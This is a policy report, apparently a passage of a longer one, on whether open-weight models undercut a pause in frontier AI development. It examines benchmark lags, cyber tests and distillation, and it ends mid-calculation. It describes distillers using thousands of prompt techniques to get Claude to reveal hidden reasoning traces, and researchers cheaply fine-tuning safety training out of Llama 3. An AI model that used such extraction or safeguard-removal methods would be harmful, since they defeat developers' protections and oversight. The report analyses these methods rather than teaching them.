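# Open-Weight AI and the Feasibility of a Pause

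## The argument that open models make a pause futile

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. A pause is a deliberate halt to the training or research that would produce more capable models; people may go on using existing ones. Proposals for a pause usually address a few American companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, because they build the most capable models. Other developers, many of them Chinese, publish open-weight models that are fairly close in capability. A common objection to a pause is that these developers would still reach the same capabilities a little later, so a halt by the leading companies would achieve almost nothing.

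### Open weights and open source

A language model is physically a very large file of numbers, called parameters or weights, and a short program that uses them to turn one text into another. Microsoft (2026), in an industry letter defending open-weight models, described them as models that people can inspect, modify and run on their own infrastructure. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights, and outsiders send requests to a service that the developer or a licensed provider runs. Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, a guest lecture at Harvard, counted Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen, Moonshot AI's Kimi, Zhipu's GLM and the DeepSeek models as open-weight families, and gave OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude as examples of closed ones.

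Open source is a stricter term. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, defines open-source AI as requiring the developer to publish the parameters, the complete code for training and running the system, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. Hardly any prominent model qualifies. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) covered sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the required information about its data. Lambert's examples of fully open models, such as Pythia and OLMo, come mostly from research groups. He placed Nvidia's Nemotron between open-weight and fully open because Nvidia releases much, but not all, of the data. In ordinary usage "open source" covers all of these models, and several writers discussed below use it that way.

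Someone who has only the weights can run and adapt the model, but cannot repeat its training, let alone train its successor. This matters for a pause because publication spreads one level of capability, while the developer keeps the method for reaching the next. Publication is also irreversible. The owner of a closed model controls every copy, whereas anyone can strip the safeguards from published weights, as Xataka's *Frenar la IA suena a proteger a la humanidad* points out. Licences may set conditions (Kimi K3's requires large hosting businesses to sign a separate agreement), though Lambert notes that many such terms have never come before a court.

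### Training and running a model

Training sets the weights. Running a model, which engineers call inference, uses the weights without changing them.

Training has several stages. In pre-training, the model predicts the next fragment of text, across trillions of fragments, and the developer adjusts the weights to reduce its errors. Fine-tuning continues the training on a much smaller set of chosen examples, for instance to make the model follow instructions. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks such as programming problems, and the developer adjusts the weights to make high-scoring kinds of attempt more likely. A developer can also use a shortcut called distillation, training one model on the outputs of another.

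The usual measure of a training run's size is its training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). Take the largest version of Llama 3.1, which Meta published in July 2024. It has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens, or text fragments. A rule of thumb allows six operations per parameter per token:

6 × (405 × 10⁹) × (15.6 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP

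Nvidia's H100, a common data-centre chip, can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second and might reach 40 percent of that in practice. The training run would therefore take one chip some 3,000 years, or 16,000 chips ten weeks. Running the model takes only about two operations per parameter per token. A thousand-token answer takes roughly 8 × 10¹⁴ FLOP, so the training compute would be enough to generate about 47 billion such answers. A group far too poor to train a model of this size might therefore still be able to run one.

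### Transformative capability

Advocates of a pause mostly fear AI with transformative capability, and opponents often hope for it. Transformative capability means the ability to change the economy or science on the scale of the industrial revolution. Because it is defined by a system's effects, it is hard to forecast or to write into a rule. Forecasters often use narrower milestones instead, but these differ considerably from one another.

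An automated coder could do all the programming at a leading AI company while people still decided what to build. With automated AI research, the system would also choose the questions, design the experiments and interpret the results. If each generation of models could build a better one in this way, the result would be recursive self-improvement. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* explains that coding is especially important in this sequence because AI research is mostly software work, so a model that writes code on its own can help build its successor. A third milestone, AI that outperforms experts in every field, also covers medicine, law and much else that has little to do with software.

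None of these milestones is the same as change on the scale of the industrial revolution. An AI company might have an automated coder while the wider economy stayed much the same. Conversely, Itay Knaan Harpaz, a technology executive, expects existing models to transform the economy within a few years even if nobody trains a better one. A forecast of when open models will become "transformative" therefore means little unless the forecaster specifies the milestone.

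### Who stops, and what stops

The best-known proposal is an open letter that the non-profit Future of Life Institute published in March 2023. It called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had long warned of catastrophe from AI, refused to sign it. He wrote in *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down* (TIME, 2023) that a six-month pause would be better than nothing, but that the letter understated the danger and asked for too little.

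Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has since given a different reason for thinking the letter mistaken. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he argued that researchers could not have learned much about controlling strong models from the weak ones of 2023, so they would have had little to do during a pause. He thinks they would have plenty to do during one now.

The 2023 letter addressed every laboratory, but a single company could also pause on its own. Amodei claims that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. A single country could impose a pause by law, as the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, a bill before the US Congress, would do for advanced development. Several countries could also agree to pause and check one another's compliance.

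Proposals also differ in what has to stop. A halt to training would prevent new, stronger models but let researchers keep looking for better methods in small experiments. A halt to research would also cover some or all of those experiments, such as those that use AI systems to automate AI research. A halt to deployment would only keep finished models from the public. Elon Musk suggested something similar. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, he said that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could withhold new capabilities. Capabilities would keep growing inside companies under such a policy, so it is not a pause in the sense used here. It would still affect open developers, because they need to query a model to distil it.

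Much of the 2026 debate concerned "pacing", a weaker idea than a pause. According to Fist and Khan, more than 1,300 employees of American AI companies signed a letter asking their government to support international work on tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Fist and Khan thought the word needed defining before asking whether policy should follow. Amodei takes pacing to mean that training and technical progress continue, but companies have enough time to make each model safe and outside evaluators have enough time to confirm that it is. He rejects a full stop, calling a pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026).

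### The argument in five steps

People seldom spell out the whole objection from open models. Set out in order, it runs like this:

1. Open-weight models follow closed ones by months.
2. Open-weight models would keep advancing if the leading companies stopped.
3. The computing that their developers need will become widely available.
4. Nobody could reliably detect or stop their training.
5. So a pause buys little time.

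Premise 1 is about the lag so far, which is the time between a closed model reaching a level of capability and an open-weight model reaching it. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put one leading open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, 93 days behind in December 2026.

Premise 2 is about what would happen if the leader stopped, which has not happened yet. The lag describes followers who can learn from a leader that is still advancing. If the leader stopped, what would matter is the catch-up time, which is how long a follower would need to reach the leader's level. This can differ considerably from the lag. For example, if open developers are six months behind and would advance at half their present speed with nobody to copy, their catch-up time would be a year. ChinaTalk compares the Chinese laboratories to a cyclist riding in the leader's slipstream. They distil American models,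 buy older training data cheaply and adopt methods that others have already paid to prove. People who accept premise 2 think that the followers would continue at much the same speed without these advantages, or at least that they would not stop.

Premise 3 rests on two trends. Chips are becoming cheaper and more common, and algorithmic progress (improvement in methods and data) is reducing the training compute needed for a given capability. If both trends continue, many groups will eventually be able to afford a run that only a few companies can afford today. Premise 4 is that such groups could work unobserved. They might rent capacity under false pretences, or they might use decentralised training, which links machines with many owners in many places over the ordinary internet, leaving no large data centre for an inspector to find.

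People disagree about whether a delay of a year or two counts as "little". Amodei thinks that even one or two extra years before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk if researchers spent them on safety. Knaan Harpaz thinks a couple of years is not enough. The two could agree on every number in the first four premises and still disagree about whether the pause was worth having.

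### What people conclude from it

Many who accept the premises conclude that pausing is pointless or worse. *The U.S. should build open models, not ban them*, by the investment firm Foundation Capital, argues that the United States can decide which models its own companies distribute, buy or support, but cannot keep Chinese laboratories from releasing theirs. Since open frontier models will exist regardless, the firm would rather have Americans build some of them. Xataka adds that copies of Qwen and DeepSeek are already on servers and hard drives all over the world, so rules against open models would mainly hold back developers in Europe and the United States.

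In Washington the same reasoning usually appears as an argument about China. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, said in September 2026 that the country would lose its competitive edge over China under a moratorium, according to a Reuters report relayed in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026). The two arguments are easy to confuse because so many of the strongest open-weight developers are Chinese, but either can hold without the other. If Chinese companies stopped publishing their weights, the argument from open models would lose most of its force, but Johnson's worry would remain. If the US and Chinese governments agreed to stop together, his worry would fade, but a developer in a third country could still publish a stronger model.

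Others accept that open models exist but still want the leading laboratories to stop. In *Open Weight Models are not the immediate problem*, danielms (2026), who discloses that he works for a company serving such models, argues that stopping frontier development does not require banning open weights, because current open models are not capable enough to begin recursive self-improvement and smaller laboratories lack the computing power for it. *It Is Untenable*, a post criticising AI scenarios that leave out open models, draws nearly the opposite lesson, arguing that a slowdown might reduce the danger of a laboratory losing control of its own system while doing nothing about engineered viruses or drone assassinations, which may require less capable AI. *AI 2027*, a well-known forecasting scenario, has a branch in which the leaders slow down and superintelligent AI reaches the public in mid-2028,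 but it omits what open models can do by then.

Another group concludes that controls have to reach the hardware. Knaan Harpaz (2026) makes the fullest case for this in *We need a hardware moratorium now*. He puts open models three months to a year and a half behind the leading ones, depending on the measure, and says the exact figure hardly matters. Even if the leading companies solved every safety problem in their own models, he argues, an open model would soon reach the same level, or someone could steal a leading model's weights, and users could then remove the protections. He cites researchers who fine-tuned the safety training out of Llama 3 70B, a mid-sized Meta model, in under an hour on one chip for less than $2.50.

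Knaan Harpaz proposes a full halt to the production and sale of new AI chips for data-centre training clusters. He argues that ideas and code spread freely and data centres are easy to hide, whereas a chip factory is hard to hide. A leading-edge factory costs more than $20 billion, takes years to build and depends on lithography machines from a single Dutch company, ASML. Harpaz accepts that open models follow closely and that nobody can verify limits on training, but his policy is meant to make premise 3 of the numbered argument false. Existing chips would stay in use, but he expects the halt to cap the size of the largest training runs. He also expects it to hurt open developers more than the leading companies, because the leading companies already own their clusters.

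Knaan Harpaz published the post to test the argument before writing for a wider audience, and he lists several ways it could fail. China might refuse to take part. The chips already sold might be enough for a dangerous run, or better algorithms might make one possible on commodity hardware. Models might also improve mainly by "thinking longer" when they run, which a limit on new training clusters would do little to prevent. One commenter doubted his claim that the incentives to continue the race are growing, since public concern over wages is growing too, and thought it unclear how much the cost of a halt is rising. The same commenter found him overconfident about verification and asked how hard it would be to hide distributed training. Harpaz replied that he meant only verification of the hardware moratorium and that he does not believe anyone can verify limits on software or compute, which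 concedes the commenter's point for chips already sold.

Krueger (2026) made a similar call in *Systematically dismantle the AI compute supply chain*. Anthropic also looks to the supply chain, but it wants tighter chip controls on China without any moratorium in the United States, arguing that Chinese companies cannot build more powerful models than American ones without American chips.

### Which premises matter for which pause

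A pause by one company depends almost entirely on premise 1. Its closed rivals keep training without hiding it, and open-weight developers can still learn from frontier models that keep improving. The company can pause only until its lead runs out, and a closed competitor would probably catch up before any open model did.

When a whole country stops, the dispute is mainly about premise 2. Foreign developers can continue lawfully and openly, so whether the pause is futile depends mainly on how fast they would progress without the leaders ahead of them. Amodei's rule is that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over authoritarian states. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough and got no clear answer. ChinaTalk disputes what it describes as a common intuition that China would continue at about the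 same rate and then overtake. Premise 3 also matters, because a country that controls the supply of chips has some influence over what foreign developers can train.

An international agreement would bind the states where the open developers work, which would mostly settle the question of who would openly carry on. The remaining problem would be evasion, by a signatory in secret or by a small group, which requires both available computing (premise 3) and concealment (premise 4). Any agreement also needs willing parties, a condition that the five steps leave out. Gao Wen, a member of China's national advisory committee on AI, told a forum in Hong Kong in December 2026 that "development is paramount", according to Faisal (2026), in *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research*.

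It also matters what a pause stops. A pause on training but not research is vulnerable to premise 3, because each improvement in methods lets developers do more below the FLOP limit. A pause on research would slow those improvements, but inspectors would have to police experiments much smaller than a frontier training run, which makes premise 4 harder to answer. Withholding finished models bears mainly on premises 1 and 2. ChinaTalk reasons that if distillation and similar methods save Chinese laboratories about six months, holding back each new American model for an extra six months would deprive them of roughly six months of new models to learn from.

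## How far open models trail closed ones

In measurements from 2026, the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by two to ten months, with most estimates between four and eight. Models small enough to run on one consumer graphics card trail further. The estimates support the argument's first premise, that open models follow closed ones by months. But a two-month lag leaves far less room for a pause than a ten-month lag, and much of the spread in estimates comes from how each group measures the lag.

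### How to compute a lag

To measure how far an open model trails closed ones, an analyst compares their scores on the same test or combination of tests. The analyst takes the open model's score when its weights are released, finds the first closed model that had scored at least as high, and counts the days between the two releases.

Raschka did this with the Progress Index of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. According to Artificial Analysis' *AI Trends*, the index estimates general capability using item response theory, a method best known from educational testing. The method estimates each test's difficulty and each model's ability together, so models given somewhat different tests can be compared on one scale.

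Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, scored 337. The first publicly available closed model to reach that level was Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, which came out on 1 September 2026. Moonshot published Kimi's weights on 4 November, and Raschka wrote on 3 December:

1 September to 4 November = 64 days

1 September to 3 December = 93 days

Neither model changed in the 29 days between the two figures. The first is the lag at release, which is how long the closed model had been ahead when people could first download an equal. The second is the age, on 3 December, of the best capability anyone could download. It is still counted from 1 September because no stronger open model had appeared by then. This current lag grows by one day every day and drops when a stronger open model comes out. Lags at release are the low points of this cycle, so quoting only those understates how far behind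 open models usually are.

Lags at release also vary widely from model to model. Raschka found 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B, 130 for DeepSeek-R1, 95 for Kimi K3 and 175 for Amazon Ergo, the strongest American open-weight model in December 2026. One reason is that the closed frontier rises in steps. Ergo scored 323, a level Claude Fable 5 had reached on 9 June. If Kimi K3.1 Pro had also scored 323, 14 points below its actual score, its lag at release would have been 148 days instead of 64.

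### General capability

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks progress in AI, averages the gap over the whole cycle. It uses the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines the results of many benchmarks. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch AI took the best open model available and found the latest date on which the leading closed model was not significantly better. The average lag was four months. The average difference in score was 8 points (90 percent confidence interval 7 to 11). The units are arbitrary, but Epoch AI noted that when the index launched, five points corresponded roughly to a doubling in the length of task that a model could complete.

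This result depends heavily on the phrase "significantly better." Epoch re-estimated the scores many times from random resamples of the benchmark results and counted an open model as having caught up if it scored higher than the closed one in at least 5 percent of them. An open model could therefore "catch up" while still scoring slightly lower. When Epoch required the open model's best estimate to be higher, the average lag rose to six months. Raschka's rule has no such tolerance, so six months is the fairer comparison with his figures. The gap in points also suggests that four months is somewhat low. Epoch compares that gap to the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart.

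Some tolerance is reasonable, though, because the scores are uncertain. Epoch's best estimate for Kimi K2.6, an open model from April 2026, was 151.6, with an interval from 148.4 to 159.3. The upper end is above the best estimate of 158.2 for GPT-5.5.

An earlier Epoch AI estimate, from October 2025, covered the period since January 2023. It measured the time lag between the open and closed frontiers, again ignoring differences that were not statistically significant. The average lag was 3.5 months, with a 90 percent interval of 1.1 to 5.3, but it varied widely. DeepSeek-V2 took about 14 months to catch up with GPT-4, whereas Llama 3.1 405B matched Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best closed model at the time. Epoch describes the 2026 gap as slightly larger, but four months is well inside the earlier interval and the method had changed, so the two figures are weak evidence that open models were falling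 further behind.

Mozilla measured the lag in a different unit, the time horizon, which is the length of task (in the time a skilled person would need) that a model completes half the time. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, supplies the data. Mozilla fitted trends to them and got a lag of about 4.4 months, with the time horizon of closed models doubling every 5.5 months. At any given date, then, closed models can handle tasks about 1.74 times as long as open models can:

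2^(4.4 / 5.5) ≈ 1.74

Mozilla also estimated that the time horizon of open models doubles every 3.9 months. If open and closed models both continued to improve at their estimated rates, open models would overtake closed ones in about eleven months. That is hard to believe, because open developers learn so much from the leading closed ones. Mozilla describes its calculation as a simplified reproduction, and the two growth rates are probably less reliable than the estimated lag.

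The longest official estimate comes from CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In April 2026 it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on benchmarks from five domains, using a method inspired by item response theory, and judged the model about eight months behind the frontier. That is twice Epoch's average for the same spring. CAISI found a shorter lag of about six months for GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Zhipu (now Z.ai) released in June with overall capabilities similar to those of GPT-5.2, from December 2025.

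All of these analysts put several years or several kinds of model on a single scale. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) argues that this is a mistake over long periods, because people design each benchmark to separate the models of its time and lose interest in it once every model does well. The paper divides the history of language models into three eras, chooses a few benchmarks for each, and measures how long open models took to match the closed model that began the era. Open models took 8.5 months to match OpenAI's o1-preview, which began the reasoning era in September 2024. In the current era of agents, which carry out long tasks with tools, Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months and GLM-5.2 passed GPT-5.2 after six.

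Cloutier and colleagues conclude that the time to catch up halves with every era. Three eras are little evidence for such a strong claim, and the fall from 8.5 months to six is less than a third. The measured lag also depends heavily on the choice of tests. Raschka's 130-day lag for the original DeepSeek-R1 runs from the release of o1-preview, so on his index R1 had caught up by January 2025. On Cloutier and colleagues' tests, R1 was still 12.1 points short, and only a version from May 2025 closed the gap. The lag in matching o1-preview is therefore either four months or eight and a half, depending on which of two reasonable sets of benchmarks is used.

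The gap also varies with the kind of work, which a single average doesn't show. In Mozilla's comparison, which relies mostly on tests that companies ran themselves, Kimi K3 nearly matches OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line work, with a score of 88.3 to Sol's 88.8. On expert knowledge work, Claude Fable 5 leads Kimi K3 by 92 Elo points, which under the usual Elo formula means graders would prefer Fable 5's work about 63 percent of the time. On a test of finding several facts scattered through a million-token text, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 89 percent and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 41 percent.

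### Cyber capability

Several institutes have measured the lag separately for cyberattacks. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) regards this lag as time for defenders to strengthen their systems using the best closed models, before comparable capabilities become available without safeguards.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) tested models on 70 short tasks, such as reverse-engineering a program or exploiting a flaw in a website, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. DeepSeek V4 Pro was comparable to Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, read the DeepSeek result less favourably, placing the model somewhere between Opus 4.5 and GPT-5. GPT-5 came out in August 2025, so on that reading the lag could be anywhere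 from five months to more than eight.

AISI also ran longer simulated attacks. One, The Last Ones, has 32 steps across a corporate network of about 20 machines and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours, by AISI's estimate. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, getting about as far as Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. AISI gives this result less weight because it has only a few such simulations. It also cannot tell whether a stalled model lacked the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to sustain a long plan. The second explanation would also matter for automated AI research, which requires long chains of work too.

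Across both kinds of test, AISI put the lag at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025. CAISI also judged GLM-5.2's cyber capabilities similar to those of Opus 4.6. But in April 2026, two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, had already brought some of the largest jumps that AISI had seen since it began testing. AISI warned that its figures do not predict whether open models will make similar jumps.

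By October, GLM-5.3 had replaced GLM-5.2 as the leading open model in this field. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it 6 to 7 months behind closed models on the Cyber ECI. Epoch AI first built this index from about fifteen benchmarks, most of which test whether a model can turn a known flaw into a working attack. The lag is at the upper end of AISI's range, but it was measured for a newer model and on a different mix of tests, so it does not establish that the gap had grown since July.

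AISI and CAISI also tested Kimi K3 on ExploitBench, which records how far a model gets towards a working attack. CAISI reported a score of 32 percent, and GLM-5.2 had scored 24 percent. TechInformed reported that in 41 tasks involving V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, Kimi K3 never managed to execute code of its own choosing, while the strongest comparison models did so in 20 tasks on average. The testers had switched off the closed models' safeguards, and Kimi K3's overall estimate was unusually uncertain because it depended on ExploitBench alone. Even so, the lag at this level cannot be given in months, because the open model has not reached it.

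### Where the measurements go wrong

Developers can train for a test once they have seen its questions. The effect is clear across 17 benchmarks, nine with public questions and eight with private ones, when one measures the time between a closed model first crossing a score threshold and an open model crossing the same one. Thresholds were usually set every five percentage points. Across about 110 of these intervals, from scores that include DeepSeek V4 Pro's, open models trailed by 4 to 6 months on the public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months on the private ones.

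Both open and closed developers can train their models for public tests, which distorts the measured lag only if one side does it more. Epoch AI thinks that open developers probably do, which would make open models look closer to the frontier than they are. Cloutier and colleagues explain that a developer can build practice environments that closely resemble a benchmark's tasks and train the model in those, without copying the questions.

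The private benchmarks have their own biases, most of which make open models look further behind. To keep questions secret, testers often avoid a Chinese developer's own service and run the open model through another company that promises not to store the data. Faulty software or poor settings at that company can lower the score. AISI also used outside hosts and made no special effort to draw out the open models' best performance, so it thinks it slightly underestimated them. Cloutier and colleagues tried to limit the problem by running open models with the software, hardware and settings that people would have used at release.

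Some "private" questions have also reached closed developers. OpenAI had access to part of FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems, and testing closed models on the ARC-AGI puzzles means sending the puzzles to their developers' servers. If this raised closed models' scores, they crossed thresholds too early and the measured lags came out too long. Luck also lengthens the measured lags, because the first model to cross a threshold has often scored above its true ability, and testers usually run more closed models than open ones, which gives closed models more chances at a lucky score. The estimate of 8 to 10 months is therefore probably somewhat too long, and the estimate of 4 to 6 months too short.

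Missing results can make the measured lag too large or too small. In October 2025, Epoch AI had too few results to score some of the newest open models, including OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, and said that the current gap probably looked larger than it was. The threshold calculation can understate the lag, because it averages only over levels that an open model has eventually reached. It leaves out the slowest cases, such as the level Kimi K3 missed on ExploitBench, until an open model reaches them.

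The gap may be larger in ordinary work than any of the tests show. Cloutier and colleagues found that Kimi K3 scored higher than Claude Fable 5 on their composite, yet they still prefer Fable 5 for daily work, partly because Anthropic has built better products around it. In *On Kimi K3*, Zvi put Kimi K3 at least four months behind, with a median guess of six. He expected its benchmark results to overstate its ability, since Moonshot reported all of them at maximum effort, which typically used many more tokens than closed models use in similar tests.

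All the lags so far count from a closed model's public release, but companies have their models earlier. GPT-4 finished training 218 days before its release, according to Cloutier and colleagues. They also considered the possibility that Anthropic finished training Mythos in mid-February 2026, 114 days before it released Fable 5. Counted from that assumed date, Amazon Ergo's lag would be 289 days instead of 175.

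Open developers also delay releasing their models, so the lag should be corrected by the difference between the open and closed delays. Abdullahi reported in *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* that Z.ai had announced GLM-5.3 but was holding back the weights until it finished its safety work. Measuring to the announcement would give a shorter lag than measuring to the release of the weights. The closed companies' delay is especially important for a pause, because a company that stopped training would still have its best unreleased model, and open developers would be further behind that model than behind any on the public charts.

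These problems also make it hard to say whether the lag is growing or shrinking. AISI found a narrower gap on cyber tasks than in 2025, and its earlier *Frontier AI Trends Report* said the overall gap had narrowed over two years, to between four and eight months on external data. On the 17 benchmarks, however, the gap was smallest around the release of DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 and grew afterwards. Zvi adds that even a shorter lag can represent more progress than it used to, because models now improve faster. The evidence supports a lag of several months throughout 2025 and 2026, without a clear trend.

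### Lag and catch-up time

All these lags come from a period when closed companies kept releasing better models, so they don't measure how long open models would take to catch up after a halt, which could be longer. On Epoch's scale, Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking scored 145.6 in November 2025 and Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 in April 2026, a gain of six points in about five and a half months. At that rate, Moonshot would need a little over seven months to gain the eight points that separated open from closed models that spring, whereas Epoch's average lag was four months. This estimate is rough, because the scores have wide intervals and other open developers might move faster. It also assumes that Moonshot would keep up its pace without new closed models to study.

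## How fast open models would catch up if the leaders stopped

If the leading companies stopped, open-weight developers would keep improving their models, but probably more slowly than they do now. Some of their progress comes from their own research, which would continue. The rest comes from the leaders, through distillation, published methods, former staff and proof that something can be done at all, and they would gradually run out of new things to learn this way. How much they slow down depends on how much of their progress comes from each source.

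The claim that Chinese laboratories mostly copy American ones is therefore a reason to expect a pause to hold them back for a long time, while the claim that they barely need American models is a reason to expect them to catch up quickly.

### What poorer developers can copy

Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu combined. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) considers three ways to make up for such a disadvantage: finding better methods faster than the leaders, copying their methods, and using their models. Each narrows the gap only if it helps the poorer developer much more than the richer one.

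Epoch AI expects the leaders to innovate faster than poorer developers, if anything, because testing new methods takes compute. Most of what AI companies spend on compute goes to experiments. The richer companies also pay better, with junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earning about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for the cost of living. Modern language models, scaling laws and reasoning models all came from OpenAI and Google. Poorer developers have made advances too. DeepSeek devised a way to reduce the memory that a model needs while running, and a form of reinforcement learning that takes less compute. A shortage of chips also pushes developers to risk trying unproven methods that might save a lot of compute.

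Developers can copy methods quickly. A small academic team built a rival to AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months, when only an outline of AlphaFold 2 was public. The rival scored about 80 percent on a standard accuracy measure, compared with about 90 percent for AlphaFold 2. After OpenAI released o1, several developers had their own reasoning models within months. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek-R1, one of these models, took 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, compared with a speculative estimate of 4 × 10²⁵ for o1.

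Even so, a follower that fully understood a new method on the day of its release would still have to train a model with it, which might take three months. Followers also need time to understand new methods. MiniMax and Zhipu use much more compute for experiments than for their final training runs, and they could skip most of those experiments if copying were enough. The leaders can copy too, most easily from developers who publish their work.

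Using the leaders' models, mainly by distillation, helps poorer developers most. When DeepSeek used R1 to train smaller Qwen models, they reached a given score on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, with several times less pre-training compute than ordinary models needed. On a mathematics test, they needed over a hundred times less. Epoch AI thinks distillation probably reduces the compute needed several-fold across a broad range of tasks. Distillation can shrink a model only so far before its performance drops. R1 scored 71.5 percent on GPQA, while its 32-billion-parameter student scored 62.1 percent and its 1.5-billion-parameter student scored 33.8 percent.

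Epoch tentatively concludes that distillation shrinks a tenfold compute gap several-fold but does not close it, and that poorer developers probably cannot compete at the frontier. But those developers might still catch up if the frontier stopped moving.

### How much distillation contributes

In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of them, Moonshot for over 3.4 million and DeepSeek for about 150,000. The exchanges focused on programming, using software tools and step-by-step reasoning. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. A developer that switches this quickly clearly values the leader's newest model,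 and a pause would stop the supply of new ones.

The later campaigns were much larger. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, attributed over 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba, and over 23 million to Moonshot. The labs mainly wanted Claude's reasoning traces, the working it writes out before it answers. Anthropic normally shows users only a summary of these traces, so the labs looked for prompts that would make Claude reveal the rest. One lab tried more than twelve thousand requests, each with a different technique, and built a larger campaign on the few that succeeded.

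Anthropic said on 12 October that new safeguards had cut the reasoning tokens extracted by distillers by 90 to 99 percent, according to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*. It had also banned tens of thousands of accounts. These are the company's own figures, and they don't cover every route. Some laboratories buy logs of other people's conversations with Claude, a practice that Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) describes as hard to stop. The US government might also impose sanctions, a possibility that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent raised in July, but NDTV's *Trump Administration Weighs Forcing US Firms To Disclose Chinese AI use* reported in mid-November that officials had so far taken no punitive action.

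None of this shows how much distillation improves the student model. Anthropic counts exchanges, and it has both a commercial and a political interest in the answer, since it argues that the campaigns strengthen the case for chip controls. Lambert, who trains open models, is more sceptical. In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, he dismissed DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges as negligible. He estimated that Moonshot and MiniMax together obtained 150 to 400 billion tokens, enough to noticeably improve the later stages of training, but he would not call distillation crucial to what Chinese laboratories can do. His main reason is that in reinforcement learning a model has to learn from its own attempts, which take most of the compute to produce, and another model's answers can't replace them.

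Lambert, posting later as natolambert, wrote in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* that distillation can help a developer enter a new field, such as research-level physics. The developer collects a leading model's answers and fine-tunes on them to get started, then goes through a long process of data filtering and reinforcement learning. Lambert added that the strongest model is often not the best one to distill from, and that distillation matters less as reinforcement learning accounts for more of the final performance.

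Lambert made his token estimate before the much larger campaigns became known. At the same 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, Alibaba's campaign would have yielded 1.5 to 3.8 trillion tokens. But the stronger part of his case is his argument about reinforcement learning, which doesn't depend on the amount of data. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* likewise predicts that losing distillation permanently would be a temporary setback, worst for the independent laboratories and milder for large technology companies that have plenty of their own data.

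Anthropic's October safeguards could eventually provide a test of how much distillation matters. If the safeguards work and distillation matters a lot, the lag of the laboratories that relied on Claude should grow over the following months. Kimi K3.1 Pro, with its 64-day lag, came out too early to count. Moonshot published its weights 23 days after the safeguards were announced and must have gathered most of its training data before the announcement.

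Followers could keep distilling the leaders' closed models during a pause on training, since those models would stay in use. This could bring followers up to the level at which the leaders had stopped. Models that the leaders had never released would be harder to copy. Anthropic reported no distillation attempts against Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, which the general public cannot use.

### A model of the follower

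The most explicit calculation of catch-up time comes from an economist at Texas A&M University. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models two countries, a leader and a follower that starts six months behind. Capability is a number that equals 0 when a system can automate the engineering side of AI research and 1 when it surpasses human scientists in every field. The scenario begins with the leader at 0, which puts it some way ahead of the AI of 2026. The follower's progress has two parts:

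progress per month = own research + δ × (leader's capability − follower's capability)

The second part is what Gan calls diffusion, and it covers everything the follower takes from the leader. The constant δ is the fraction of the gap that the follower closes each month by learning from the leader, and its value is 0.1063. The gap at the start is 0.0585. The follower's own research would run at 0.0016 a month if it had the leader's capability, but weaker models are less help with research, which reduces the speed by about an eighth. In the first month, therefore:

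own research: 0.0016 × 0.874 ≈ 0.0014

from the leader: 0.1063 × 0.0585 ≈ 0.0062

total: 0.0076

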